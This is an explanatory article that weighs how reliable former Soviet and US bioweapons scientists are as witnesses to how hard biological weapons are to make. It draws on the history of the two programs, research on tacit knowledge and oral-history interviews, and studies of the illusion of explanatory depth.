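# How reliable is the testimony of former Soviet and US bioweapons scientists about the difficulty of making biological weapons?

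## Who were the weapons scientists, and what have they said about how hard the work was?

Biological weapons use bacteria, viruses or toxins from living things to spread disease deliberately. Several states worked on them in the twentieth century, and the United States and the Soviet Union ran large secret programs that employed microbiologists, engineers and technicians. After 1989 some of these people began to describe their work to intelligence officers, journalists, legislators and scholars. Much of the argument that biological weapons are hard to make rests on such first-hand testimony, as does part of the argument that they are not.

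### Two programs and a treaty

The Army ran the American program, which began during the Second World War. By the late 1960s its Chemical Corps had a research laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, an open-air test site at Dugway in Utah and a factory at Pine Bluff in Arkansas that loaded agents into bombs and spray tanks (Tucker and Mahan 2009, *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program*). The stockpile held seven agents, three lethal and four incapacitating. According to *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the program had only just reached fruition after 25 years of effort when President Richard Nixon ended it on 25 November 1969. Its best-known veteran is William Patrick, who rose over two decades to head product development at Fort Detrick. He stayed on to do defensive work after Nixon closed the program, according to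 the journalists' history *Germs* (excerpted by Barnes & Noble).

The Soviet program started in the 1920s and continued under the Russian Federation into at least the 1990s. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* summarizes a 900-page history from 2012 by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who rank the program as by far the largest that any nation has undertaken. From the 1970s, much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organization. The Irish Times' *Revealed secret Soviet plans for biological weapons* reports that it had several thousand scientists and technicians. President Boris Yeltsin ordered the work to stop in 1992, but by January 1993 The Spectator (1993) was reporting signs of disobedience.

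The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, after the American program had ended but before the Soviet one did. Its first article forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile or keep biological agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes, along with equipment for delivering such agents as weapons. The ban depends on purpose, so the same culture in the same vessel may be lawful vaccine work or a treaty violation. The convention did not provide for inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and, at about the same time, began a massive expansion of its program. The veterans' later testimony reflects this legal difference. Americans who describe Fort Detrick in the 1960s are describing work that was lawful when they did it, while Biopreparat scientists are describing a breach of a treaty. Leitenberg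 and Zilinskas also note that present-day Russia has made it a crime to reveal information about the Soviet program.

Outsiders had little evidence of the expansion while it was under way. In 1979 anthrax killed people in the city of Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military biological facility, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Christopher Davis, who served on Britain's Defence Intelligence Staff, recalls in Frontline's *Dr. Christopher Davis* that Sverdlovsk caused considerable worry in London in the 1980s, but that others were very skeptical. The National Security Archive relates that in late October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a leading Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and began to describe the system's scope.

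Scholars still dispute how much Washington knew before then. The political scientist Frank Smith argues that the United States was aware of the Soviet program throughout the Cold War. The biosecurity scientist Kavita Berger reviewed his book in the Arms Control Association's *Playing Offense and Defense on Biological Weapons* (2015). She counters that he relies on papers from the 1950s and 1960s and on contested readings of Sverdlovsk, and that very little was known between 1972 and 1989. Leitenberg and Zilinskas likewise call American intelligence from the 1970s "meager and often of dubious value". They also report learning far more from interviews with former Soviet scientists and others than from declassified records. Testimony is therefore a large part of the historical record of the Soviet program, and readers who distrust it have no full archive to consult instead.

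### What "hard" can mean

Arguments about difficulty depend on the difference between explicit and tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge is knowledge that someone can write down and a reader can use, such as the printed instructions for staining a microscope slide. Tacit knowledge is know-how that its holder has gained by practice and cannot fully put into words. For example, a trainee and a technician follow the same staining instructions, but the trainee gets a smear and the technician gets a clean slide. When the trainee asks what she did wrong, the technician can only offer to show her. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who studied the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, made the same distinction in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). He said a trained chemist can follow a recipe, but growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel".

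Scholars define tacit knowledge differently. Berger defines it as knowledge that neither writing nor speech can transfer. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) is the main scholarly statement of the view that these weapons are hard to make, and *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016) reviewed it and printed her reply. Following the sociologist Harry Collins, she uses a wider definition, which includes knowledge too habitual or too complex to put into words and also some knowledge that people could put into words but discover only by working side by side. Under this definition, tacit knowledge is more common but less permanent, because a patient teacher could turn some of it into instructions.

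Much know-how is communal, meaning that a team holds it collectively and no single member has all of it. Philip Egert, one of the reviewers, gives a civilian example from the book. A much-debated bird flu experiment took ten years to prepare and four to carry out, and an eight-page article could not convey the skills of the large group behind it. Explicit knowledge can still spread, however. Leitenberg and Zilinskas found that one Soviet bomblet closely resembled an American design from papers the United States had declassified in the 1970s.

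Weaponization is the step of turning a disease agent into something its makers can store, deliver and rely on to cause harm. Dairy companies face a harmless version of the problem. A student can grow a yoghurt culture in a flask in a morning, but a company needs some time to develop a sachet that still sets milk in a customer's kitchen after delivery and six months on a shelf.

A barrier is anything that makes success slower, costlier or less likely, even if it doesn't stop the work altogether. If the only technician who can get a test to run leaves, her colleagues may get it working again, but they lose months. Alex Spelling, another of the reviewers, gives a larger example from the American nuclear complex. After experienced staff retired, the government had trouble reproducing a foam it had once made for Trident missile warheads, and costs rose.

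How hard it seems to make a biological weapon depends on what counts as success. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley counts a weapon as successful if it "when delivered can produce mass casualty effects, not simply highly localized contamination". By that standard, she says, the United States and the Soviet Union succeeded, although their armed forces were dissatisfied with the results, while Iraq, South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo failed. Jacques Hymans, a political scientist who admired her book, complained that it lacked a precise definition of when a state or group has succeeded. He noted that the Sverdlovsk leak might have killed tens of thousands if the wind had blown toward the town, yet by the book's account the Soviets were still years from a finished anthrax weapon. She replied that the definition was in a footnote, and conceded that it belonged in the main text. She added that Sverdlovsk was an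 accident with an agent still under development, and that an agent alone is not a weapon.

Her reply settles the question of wording, but Hymans's concern remains. Armies want precise targeting, predictable effects and safety for their own troops, while someone who wants only to kill many people needs none of these. So when a veteran of a weapons program says the work was very hard, it matters whether he means that it was hard to make a working weapon at all or to make one that met military requirements.

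### Four settings in which veterans have spoken

The same person may give different accounts in different settings without lying in any of them, because each setting calls for different things.

Governments use intelligence debriefings to learn what an adversary has. Pasechnik first spoke to officers of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, who needed to know which institutes did what and how far the work had gone. A real strength of debriefing is that officers can question a source for years and compare his answers with other secret intelligence. But the public mostly gets the results second-hand. Pasechnik gave his first press interview, to The Spectator and the BBC, only in 1993, more than three years after he defected.

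Memoirs are written to record a life, and published to sell. They can include details that no interviewer would have thought to ask about. Ken Alibek, a former deputy chief of Biopreparat who defected to the United States, wrote the most widely read memoir by a weapons scientist. Memoirists can also leave out whatever they choose, and politicians are no better than scientists about this. The National Security Archive points out that neither Nixon nor his adviser Henry Kissinger mentions the 1969 decision in his memoirs, though it ended an entire class of American weapons.

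Scholars usually interview weapons scientists to explain why a program moved quickly or slowly. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley spoke with veterans of the Soviet and US programs, and Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed about a dozen former Soviet weapons scientists over roughly ten years. An oral history project has also recorded veterans from both sides. These interviews are well suited to questions about failed batches and bad managers, which a debriefer might treat as background. But they often take place decades after the events, and the scholar decides what to ask.

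Expert opinion about future attackers differs from all of these because it is a forecast, as when a veteran tells a legislative committee what a terrorist group could do next year. His experience may make the forecast a good one, but he gained it in a state institute with a payroll and a supply office, and he is applying it to a handful of people who have neither. Officials and journalists ask for such opinions to help them decide how worried to be. The opinions often appear in print alongside the same man's recollections, with nothing to show which is which.

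### Alarm and reassurance from the same institutes

Some veterans have warned that biological weapons are easy to make, but interviews with others have become the main evidence that they are not.

Alibek is the most prominent of those who warned. The New York Times reported in February 1998 on a Soviet defector's account of hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria and scores of tons of smallpox and plague. In those years, he and Patrick also cautioned American audiences that terrorists might manage a cruder version of the work. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, after more than a decade of research that included two years of fieldwork in Kazakhstan, described the efforts she studied as "difficult, protracted, and expensive". Her Soviet interviewees told her about colleagues who faked results to avoid punishment and scientists who followed orders they knew were unfeasible. She argues that the Soviet program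 had far more money and buildings in its last twenty years than before, but still produced no weapon based on a genetically engineered agent.

Much of the conflict comes from confusing how much a superpower made with how few people, or how little money, would have sufficed. Tonnage doesn't directly measure the second, and if anything a program of that size suggests that the work required many people and a lot of money.

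Annie Jacobsen's bestseller *Biological War*, published in July 2026, shows how the claims blend. Its opening chapters, which the publisher released as *Read an excerpt from Annie Jacobsen's Biological War* (Jacobsen, 2026), draw on Alibek's recollections, the typed writings of the Soviet geneticist Igor Domaradskij, and what the weapons scientist Sergei Popov told Leitenberg. One scene is a secret meeting in 1989 at which Popov presented an animal experiment with an engineered microbe. Alibek remembers a silent room and the realization that "a new class of weapons had been found".

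That memory and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's claim that no engineered weapon ever emerged can both be true, because a result in a few laboratory animals is not yet a weapon. The excerpt also contains evidence that the work was hard. Popov and a team of fifty biochemists had worked on the problem for years, largely by hand, and researchers who handled such pathogens had made mistakes and died.

The claim that such weapons are easy to make today comes from people other than the weapons scientists. In *Annie Jacobsen and Geoff Bennett discuss Biological War on Settle In* (August 2026), Jacobsen told the broadcaster that the barrier to entry was "so incredibly low" that a person in a basement with very little knowledge of biology could make a biological weapon. She attributed this to unnamed high-ranking officials, not to anyone who had built such a weapon. The reviewer in The Spectator's *Will any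 lone fanatic soon be capable of bioterrorism?* (2026), who had worked on biosecurity in Downing Street, urged people to read the book but wrote that such a weapon still demands skill and resources beyond a lone amateur, though he thinks that margin is eroding. CTC Sentinel argued in September 2026 that Aum Shinrikyo had scientific knowledge and considerable money and still failed to build true weapons of mass destruction. This argument also rests on one group's record rather than on the weapons scientists' testimony.

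### Why the answer matters

Public claims that biological weapons are easy to make have reached the people they were meant to guard against. Ayman al-Zawahiri, then deputy leader of al-Qaeda, oversaw the group's nuclear and biological efforts (Harmouch 2026). On 15 April 1999 he sent a message to the group's military chief, which a journalist later found on a computer he had bought in Kabul. Zawahiri wrote that al-Qaeda had noticed these weapons only because its enemy kept voicing the fear that they could be "produced simply with easily available materials". He was writing privately to a colleague, so the message is good evidence of what he believed.

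Zawahiri's message is weaker evidence of who had influenced him. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna, in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, suggest that he may have had in mind the US defense secretary William Cohen, who held up a five-pound package of sugar on television in 1997 and said that the same amount of anthrax could kill half of Washington. George Tenet, the former head of the CIA, instead traced al-Qaeda's interest to Aum Shinrikyo's nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Zawahiri also did not fully accept the talk of simplicity. In the same message he argued that "looking for a specialist is the fastest, safest, and cheapest way".

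Ben Ouagrham-Gormley reports that Shoko Asahara, the leader of Aum Shinrikyo, grew suspicious of American statements about how easy biological weapons were to make. His cult had tried and failed to make them, and he speculated that the statements had been a ploy to lure terrorist groups into wasting their effort. Neither she nor Egert, who repeats the story, offers evidence for the ploy. The suspicion is more plausible than it sounds, because Leitenberg and Zilinskas describe a covert American campaign in the late 1960s that falsely hinted to Moscow at a hidden US biological program. They think the campaign may have strengthened the Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped their work on biological weapons.

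The answer also affects how governments spend money and set priorities. According to Spelling, the United States has spent tens of billions of dollars on domestic countermeasures against a large biological attack. If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right about the barriers, officials who count only materials and equipment will misjudge most programs, and would do better to watch for skilled teams, stable workplaces and competent managers. She would also add inspections to the treaty, because having to hide a program breaks up teams and encourages bad science. If the work is easier than the interviews suggest, a government following this advice could look for a large organization and miss a small one.

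Alexander Montgomery, who reviewed the book with Hymans and Egert, asked why governments should discourage anyone from pursuing the weapons if they are so hard to make, and suggested that governments might instead let their enemies waste years on something that will not work. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objected that the weapons are illegal, that the two superpowers did eventually build them, and that American intelligence has a poor record of judging who is close to succeeding. She added that what is unachievable in one context may be achievable in another. She meant this as a reason for vigilance, but it also limits her own evidence, because her witnesses can describe only the contexts in which they worked.

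## How was the interview evidence for tacit knowledge gathered, and what does it report?

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gathered her interview evidence mainly through an oral history project she ran with Kathleen Vogel. Vogel has a doctorate in chemistry from Princeton and later taught at Cornell in a department that studies how scientists and engineers work. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, an economist by training, recalls in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons* that she studied tacit knowledge as a student because companies lose money when a skilled employee leaves without training a successor.

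She also explains that veterans seemed worth interviewing because they were the closest substitute for working practitioners. Governments with nuclear weapons employ people who can tell a minister that a feared design would not work, but nobody in the West has held that position for biological weapons in decades. The American program closed in 1969 and, by her account, Britain and France gave theirs up in the 1950s. By the mid-1980s, American intelligence officials were saying that anyone with the materials, technology and scientific information could make a biological weapon, and there were no working practitioners to contradict them.

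### Who spoke, where and when

The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a philanthropic foundation, paid for the oral history. Its list of awards to the university, *Cornell University*, dates the 48-month grant to 27 September 2007. Vogel's curriculum vitae (2019) lists the project as "Living Legacy", with $290,000 in funding and work from January 2008 to December 2011.

The foundation that funded the project, Carnegie Corporation of New York, does not seem to have been paying for a particular conclusion. It listed the project in *Crafting Strategies to Control Biological Weapons* (2009), a review of its own grants, and promised a "unique report". In the same booklet, it described biological weapons as "easy to produce". The two researchers went on to publish the opposite view, which counts a little in their favor.

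Ben Ouagrham-Gormley lists her interviewees as technicians, biologists, specialists in production, testing and weaponization, managers, and administrative staff. That range suits her question because the head of a laboratory may never learn why a technician's batch failed, and the technician may not know why new equipment arrived a year late.

According to her book, the interviews took place between 2008 and 2012 in the United States, Russia and Kazakhstan. In the podcast she also mentions Soviet veterans from Uzbekistan and describes a Russian scientist who changed his mind as he talked, in a conversation she dates to soon after the anthrax letters of autumn 2001. Either the testimony behind her conclusions is older and broader than the funded project, or she has the date wrong. Software produced the podcast's transcript, and its publisher warns that the program sometimes invents whole sentences,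 so details that appear only there are not very reliable.

Even by the book's dates, Americans who spoke in 2008 were describing a program that had ended 39 years earlier. A Soviet scientist describing an institute's first years in the 1970s was looking back more than three decades.

Kazakhstan mattered because it had a large Soviet production plant at Stepnogorsk. In 2003, five years before the oral history began, the two researchers wrote a paper about converting the site to civilian use. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley had also spent two years as research director of an American nonproliferation center's office in the country. A researcher who lives near her witnesses can go back to them, see the buildings they describe and earn some trust. She also becomes less of an outsider, which may make her a more sympathetic listener than a debriefing officer.

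Vogel's *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development* is a case study of a former production facility in Kazakhstan. She was concerned about "brain drain", the fear that unemployed Soviet weapons scientists would sell their skills abroad. Using concepts from sociological studies of how technology moves from place to place, she asked which knowledge and skills go into making a biological weapon. She concluded that a militarily useful weapon is "not merely reducible to money, recipes, equipment, and infrastructure", because making one also depends on the accumulated experience of the people who did the work. She extended this conclusion to terrorists who might want to cause mass casualties.

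Both of her standards, military usefulness and mass casualties, are demanding. The council that published the study had given Vogel a fellowship in 2002, so the work probably predates the oral history. If so, Vogel, one of the two interviewers, began the 2008 interviews already persuaded that tacit knowledge was a large part of the answer. Starting with a hypothesis is normal and legitimate, but it would make the oral history more an elaboration of the idea than an independent discovery of it.

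The project also led to a film. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *The Anthrax Diaries, A Documentary, Examines Secret Bioweapons Programs* (2015) describes a 30-minute documentary directed by Slawomir Grunberg. Slava Paperno, the director of Cornell's Russian Language Program, produced it with Vogel, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Judith Reppy. The film is about the lives of Soviet weapons scientists, many of whom had trained as physicians and taken the Hippocratic Oath. Vogel's list of grants includes about $44,000 between 2010 and 2012 for a documentary called "Making Anthrax" on both the Soviet and American programs. This appears to be the same film at an earlier stage, though the finished version covers only the Soviet side. The doctors' feelings about making weapons are worth recording, but they have little bearing on how long a process took.

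The funder's pages, Vogel's curriculum vitae and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's spoken account do not say how many people the researchers interviewed, how they found them, how many others refused, or which questions they asked everyone. Nor do these sources mention a public archive of recordings or transcripts. The catalogue summary of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book calls the interviews "extensive", and Berger's review for the Arms Control Association describes a combination of interviews and a literature review, but neither gives a number. Vogel's curriculum vitae lists no single report of the kind the foundation promised in 2009. The findings came out instead in articles, the film, and the two researchers' books. Vogel's 2013 book includes a case study of Soviet anthrax weapons, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York.

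The book's notes and the researchers' files may hold more. There are also decent reasons to keep transcripts closed, since a Russian citizen who talks about the Soviet program risks prosecution. Without them, though, an outsider cannot tell whether a figure such as "two decades" came from two Americans or from twenty, or whether others gave a different answer. Vogel addressed the general problem in 2014, when she spoke to an expert workshop in Geneva on how to weigh "the validity of information generated by insider accounts".

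### What the veterans reported

The best-described case is Vector, a virus research institute that the Soviet government founded in the 1970s. It recruited from the university in nearby Novosibirsk, and its director was a well-known smallpox expert. The staff were accomplished virologists, but they had never worked on weapons. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley reports that they spent the institute's first five years on training experiments, learning to handle particular agents under strict containment and to master techniques with no counterpart in civilian laboratories. Weapons scientists from another Russian facility came to train them, and she thinks the learning would have taken much longer without their help.

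The American program started with no earlier weapons expertise, although it could recruit from Harvard, MIT and Cornell. Veterans told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that about two decades passed before they felt they knew their agents well enough to use them as weapons. Since the program began during the war, that would have been in the early 1960s, less than ten years before Nixon closed it. This timing fits a separate history's judgment that the program had only just reached fruition in 1969.

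The difference between the five years and the twenty is weak evidence for the value of a good teacher, because the two figures measure different things. The Vector figure is how long one institute took to train its staff until they had "learned the techniques". The American figure is how long a whole program, working with different agents in an earlier period of biology, took to feel confident that it "knew enough to use them as weapons". By both figures, though, strong civilian scientists with state backing needed years of further learning.

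Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also found that skill with one agent transfers poorly to another. A group that fails with one organism and switches to a second, hoping it will be easier, has to repeat much of its learning. In the podcast she calls this starting from scratch. In her book she is more careful and allows that familiarity with one type of organism can make some parts of the learning easier.

According to Egert's summary of the book in the roundtable by Eden and colleagues, both superpowers also met long delays, repeated failures and extra costs when they tried to transfer development or production from one facility or team to another. The Soviet authorities avoided creating direct links between institutes to limit how much any one person knew. As a result, a team that had made something work in small quantities could not easily talk to the people who had to make it in large ones, and the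 book connects the lack of direct links with repeated difficulty in scaling up.

These transfers are among the most useful evidence in the interviews because they come fairly close to an experiment. The receiving site presumably got the organism and the written procedures and still struggled, which is good evidence that the written instructions were insufficient. It is weaker evidence about what they left out, which may not all have been knowledge in people's heads. The book treats location as a separate factor, because the properties of materials differ between suppliers and places, and a process tuned to one site can fail at another even when the same people run it.

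Based on the interviews, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also distinguished facilities where scientists had mostly developed personal knowledge, which individuals took with them when they left, from facilities where the important knowledge was communal.

After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid former weapons scientists to stay at their old institutes, often to do peaceful research on the same organisms, so that they would not take jobs in Iran or North Korea. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks this policy made sense where knowledge was mainly personal, but argues that where it was communal, the money kept together the teams that could most readily have resumed weapons work.

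She admits that in the early 2000s she instinctively wanted to keep everyone in place, and that she changed her view only after studying how particular facilities had worked. That makes her conclusion somewhat more credible than if she had set out to find it. Her theory makes a lone amateur look unlikely to succeed, but it also makes an experienced team that is still together and short of money look more dangerous than a count of its equipment would suggest.

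### From "it took us years" to a barrier

The researchers infer tacit knowledge from veterans' reports of how long things took, who taught whom, and what went wrong after a colleague left or a process moved. They have to infer it because no veteran could tell the interviewers directly what his tacit knowledge was.

1. Skilled scientists with money, materials and access to published research needed years before they could do weapons work.
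2. They spent much of that time on trial and error, or beside experienced colleagues, so what they lacked was skill rather than supplies.
3. Written procedures did not spare the next site or team similar trouble, so the documents did not contain all of the skill.
4. Skill of this sort passes between people who work side by side, and it fades when they stop practicing or separate.
5. A program will therefore advance quickly or slowly depending on how well it lets people learn from one another, and a newcomer without skilled colleagues faces a barrier that purchases cannot remove.

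The veterans supplied the durations and the accounts of failed transfers, but the claim that skill passes mainly through shared work comes largely from research on companies and civilian laboratories. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley uses that research to interpret the interviews. That is a reasonable method, though it makes her conclusion depend on a theory of how skill passes as well as on the testimony. A reader could accept everything the veterans said and still dispute that theory.

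The inference from long delays to missing skill is the part of the argument most open to challenge, because it works by elimination. The scientists had the materials and the literature, so the shortfall must have been in skill. But late construction, safety stoppages and changes in ministry orders also delay programs, and some of the necessary science may not yet exist. The Vector case withstands this objection fairly well, because Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes the staff practicing during the five years. The American case is less secure. "Two decades before we felt we knew enough" is a judgment by people who had to satisfy an army, and it does not show how much of the twenty years was spent learning rather than waiting or arguing. Several reviewers of the book asked how much of the delay came from poor management.

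The need for tacit knowledge does not by itself show that a task is very hard. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, an article on how policymakers talk about synthetic biology, cites for a different purpose Collins's argument that people need tacit knowledge even to use household appliances that come with a manual, such as bread machines. Yet most owners of a bread machine get an acceptable loaf within a few tries. If every practical task involves some know-how that the manual leaves out, whether that know-how is a serious barrier or a nuisance depends on how long it takes to acquire and how damaging failures are along the way. This argument therefore depends mostly on the five years and the two decades.

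In Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account, those durations can vary because the speed of learning depends on conditions inside and outside a program.

The internal conditions are organization, management and social setting. Organization includes whether the people who develop a process work close to those who will scale it up, and whether anyone follows the product from beginning to end. Management affects whether a technician reports a failed batch or hides it. If she hides it, her colleagues cannot learn from the mistake, and some will repeat it. The social setting includes whether people from different disciplines share enough vocabulary to understand and trust one another. Without that vocabulary, even an excellent microbiologist and an excellent explosives engineer can misread each other's results for months.

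Among the external conditions, foreign help is less valuable than it sounds, because a recipient without enough trained people may leave donated equipment or documents unused, or lose time trying to adapt them. Political priority can protect a program's staff and budget, but leaders who make a program a priority may also set impossible deadlines or appoint loyal people over competent ones. Money matters partly because steady funding keeps a team together long enough to learn. Large sums don't guarantee results. By her figures, the American program spent about $700 million over 27 years, and the Soviet one an estimated $35 billion over roughly sixty years.

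In her chapter titles, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley sums up the US program as "scientific progress, operational failure" and the Soviet program as "failed integration." Both phrases refer to failures after the laboratory stage, when the work of many teams has to be combined.

A scheme with this many factors can explain nearly any outcome afterwards, because success can be credited to good organization and a failed program usually had something on the list wrong. It is more persuasive where it makes a claim that could have turned out false, such as that a program under heavy secrecy will learn more slowly than an open one with similar people and funds. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes this prediction in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012), an article in *International Security* that shares its main title with her later book. She also argues that the same factors hold back small programs as much as large ones,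 citing South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo. For those cases she had to rely on other evidence, because the oral history covered only American and Soviet veterans.

### Bomb designers, sapphire and the value of watching

The method has a precedent in research on nuclear weapons. In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi published *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, which drew on interviews with American weapons designers. They argued that designing a bomb takes judgment that people learn from experienced colleagues, and that some of this ability could disappear if designers stopped working and nobody replaced them. A later government would then have to partly reinvent the weapon, even if it still had the textbooks.

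In the podcast, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley refers to interviews from the mid-1990s in which nuclear weapons scientists said it takes five to ten years to turn a civilian physicist into a weapons physicist. She doesn't name the researchers, but her description fits this study. The range includes the five years at Vector, and she uses it to argue that weapons-specific expertise is a problem in general, not only in biology.

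The nuclear interviews have an advantage over hers, because American weapons laboratories were still operating in the 1990s and had taken in newcomers over several decades. A senior designer asked how long it takes to train someone could draw on many examples, some of them recent, while a founding member of Vector describing how it was founded had only one. Both kinds of answer are still recollections, and neither shows what the newcomer was learning during those years.

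Harry Collins, the sociologist whose definition of tacit knowledge Ben Ouagrham-Gormley follows, found a case in which someone could observe tacit knowledge. His article *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (2001) is about physicists who wanted very pure sapphire for detecting gravitational waves. They needed to know how slowly vibrations die away in a piece of the crystal, like judging a bell by how long it rings. Soviet researchers had reported excellent values around twenty years earlier. Western laboratories could not match them, and some of their scientists suspected that the Soviet figures were wrong or invented.

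Collins did fieldwork among these physicists and observed experiments at the University of Glasgow, where a Russian visitor was demonstrating the technique. The sample hangs from a fine thread, which needs a trace of grease. According to Hear This Idea's guest, the Western groups had been using animal grease, while the Russians used oil from human skin, applied by running the thread behind an ear or under the nose. Some people's skin was too dry and others' too oily, so even this took experience. The visitor obtained the high values in Britain, in front of people who had doubted them. By the guest's account, his hosts then practiced for about a year before they could do the same.

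An interview would probably have missed this. A physicist asked why his measurements were better would talk about the purity of the crystal or the quality of the vacuum, because physicists consider those important. Wiping the thread was a habit, and even an honest person with a good memory won't mention a habit he has stopped noticing. An observer can see it and ask about it.

Observers can also test a claim as they watch. Once the visitor had produced the high values in front of his hosts, they did not need to trust him. If two people follow the same instructions side by side and only one succeeds, an observer can look for the difference and then see whether changing it helps. When a retired scientist recalls that "only Anna could make it work," a researcher cannot tell from that what Anna did, or whether a colleague could have learned to do it in an afternoon.

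That last possibility matters for the argument about barriers. The sapphire trick was tacit for twenty years, yet it can be described in one sentence. Collins proposed that researchers could make their results easier to repeat by adding a little more information to their published reports. Once the Glasgow group knew the trick, they still had to practice, but they no longer had to work out what to try. A count of years from an interview does not separate the difficulty that writing down a fact can remove from the difficulty that only practice removes.

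Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also takes from the story the lesson that scientists persist through repeated failure when they have seen that success is possible. This bears on the American veterans' two decades, because the first generation at Fort Detrick had no such demonstration. Anyone who came later knew at least that two states had succeeded, and so may lose less time to doubt than the pioneers did, even without ever meeting them.

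Some examples from civilian biology are closer to weapons work than the sapphire example. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes one from Vogel's research, about a laboratory in New York that had published a well-known virus experiment. A young researcher came from Belgium to learn one preparatory step, which textbooks explain and universities teach. He could do it after about a year, but when he went home he could not repeat it in his own laboratory. His colleagues suspected some difference in local conditions, perhaps the water, but nobody was sure. The New York group also sometimes failed without knowing why.

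The trainee in this case had a willing teacher, no need for secrecy and a goal that everyone knew was achievable. The case is good evidence that the mechanism the veterans describe is real in biology and can cause a trained person to fail even under favorable conditions. It cannot show how large the effect was in a weapons program, or how often a trainee in the same position would have succeeded.

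Outside researchers could not have watched the weapons work, because both programs were secret while they ran and had closed by the time the interviews began. Interviews can also cover changes that an observer spending a few months in a laboratory would rarely see, such as a process moving across a country or a team declining over ten years. For the staff of Vector in the 1970s, the interviews are the only evidence available. They record that experienced virologists practiced for five years under people who already knew the work, but not how much of that time fuller written instructions would have saved.

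## Do memory and the interviewer's questions shape the answers?

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley recalled on Hear This Idea that, soon after the anthrax letters of autumn 2001, she asked a Russian veteran whether a terrorist group could make an anthrax weapon. By her account, he thought the answer was obviously yes, because the work was easy. She then asked him to explain how a terrorist would manage each stage, from obtaining the organism to releasing the finished product. At every stage he thought of something else the group would have to know or acquire, and he realized that it would need a team, since no one person could have all the expertise. By the end he had concluded that it wasn't so simple. She recalled that former American weapons scientists did the same when she gave them the exercise.

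The Russian changed his forecast during that conversation, although he learned nothing new about the Soviet program. An interviewer who stopped after the opening question would have quoted him as saying that such weapons are easy to make, but his final answer supports the opposite view. He may have corrected a careless answer or abandoned a sound one during the walk-through.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told this story from memory many years later, and she doesn't say how many Americans changed their minds or whether any refused to. The Russian gave no probabilities, so his move from "easy" to "not so simple" could have been a large or a small drop in his estimate. He had also begun by calling one kind of organism easier to work with than another. That can be true even if most groups couldn't do the whole job, so he may have contradicted himself less than it seems.

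### When explaining lowers confidence

People often discover halfway through an explanation that they can't finish it. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002). *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes their method. Participants rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required real understanding, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Later researchers used data from two of the studies to estimate that the ratings fell by about half a standard deviation, a common measure of how widely ratings spread.

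The Russian's change of mind looks much like this, but the illusion is weaker for some kinds of knowledge. Mills and Keil (2004) report in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding* that adults judge their knowledge of procedures, stories and facts much more accurately than their knowledge of how things work. For example, people don't claim to know less about making chocolate chip cookies after describing how to make them. A scientist who ran a production process for ten years knows it much as a baker knows a recipe. The illusion is therefore least likely to affect him on the stages he worked on himself, and more likely on those he knew only as another department's work, which would have been most stages in a program as divided as the Soviet one.

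Expertise does not protect people from the illusion either. *The Curse of Expertise* (2016) reports that people with more education accurately judged their grasp of generally familiar topics, but overrated their ability to explain topics from their own college major. The experiments traced this to people not realizing how much detail they had forgotten since they studied the subject. A weapons scientist who has been out of the lab for ten years could easily make the same mistake, believing he still knows how to do the work because he remembers once knowing. The effect may be smaller for him, since people remember a career better than a college major.

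In all of these experiments, people judged their own understanding, whereas Ben Ouagrham-Gormley asked the Russian what somebody else could do. Tullis and Feder (2022) studied that kind of judgment by having people learn facts and then estimate what novices would know. Learning the facts made the estimates worse. Getting people to rely less on their own knowledge, the obvious remedy, did not make the estimates more accurate. The researchers concluded that the estimates were poor mainly because people lacked good clues about what others know.

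This result counts against the veteran's opening answer, since someone who finds a task easy is a poor judge of how hard a beginner would find it. It also limits how much the walk-through could have helped. Going through the stages reminded him of what the job required but gave him no new information about terrorists, so he still had to guess whether a group could meet each requirement.

*Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) gives another reason for caution. In three online experiments with 240, 327 and 264 participants, people rated their understanding of six things, tried to explain one, and rated all six again. After trying to explain one device, they lowered their ratings for it and for the other five. In the third experiment, ratings fell even for unrelated subjects, so that struggling to explain a zipper could make someone less sure about how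 snow forms. The second and third experiments included a group who typed a description of a room instead of explaining anything. Their ratings also fell, in the second experiment by half as much as those of the people who had explained something.

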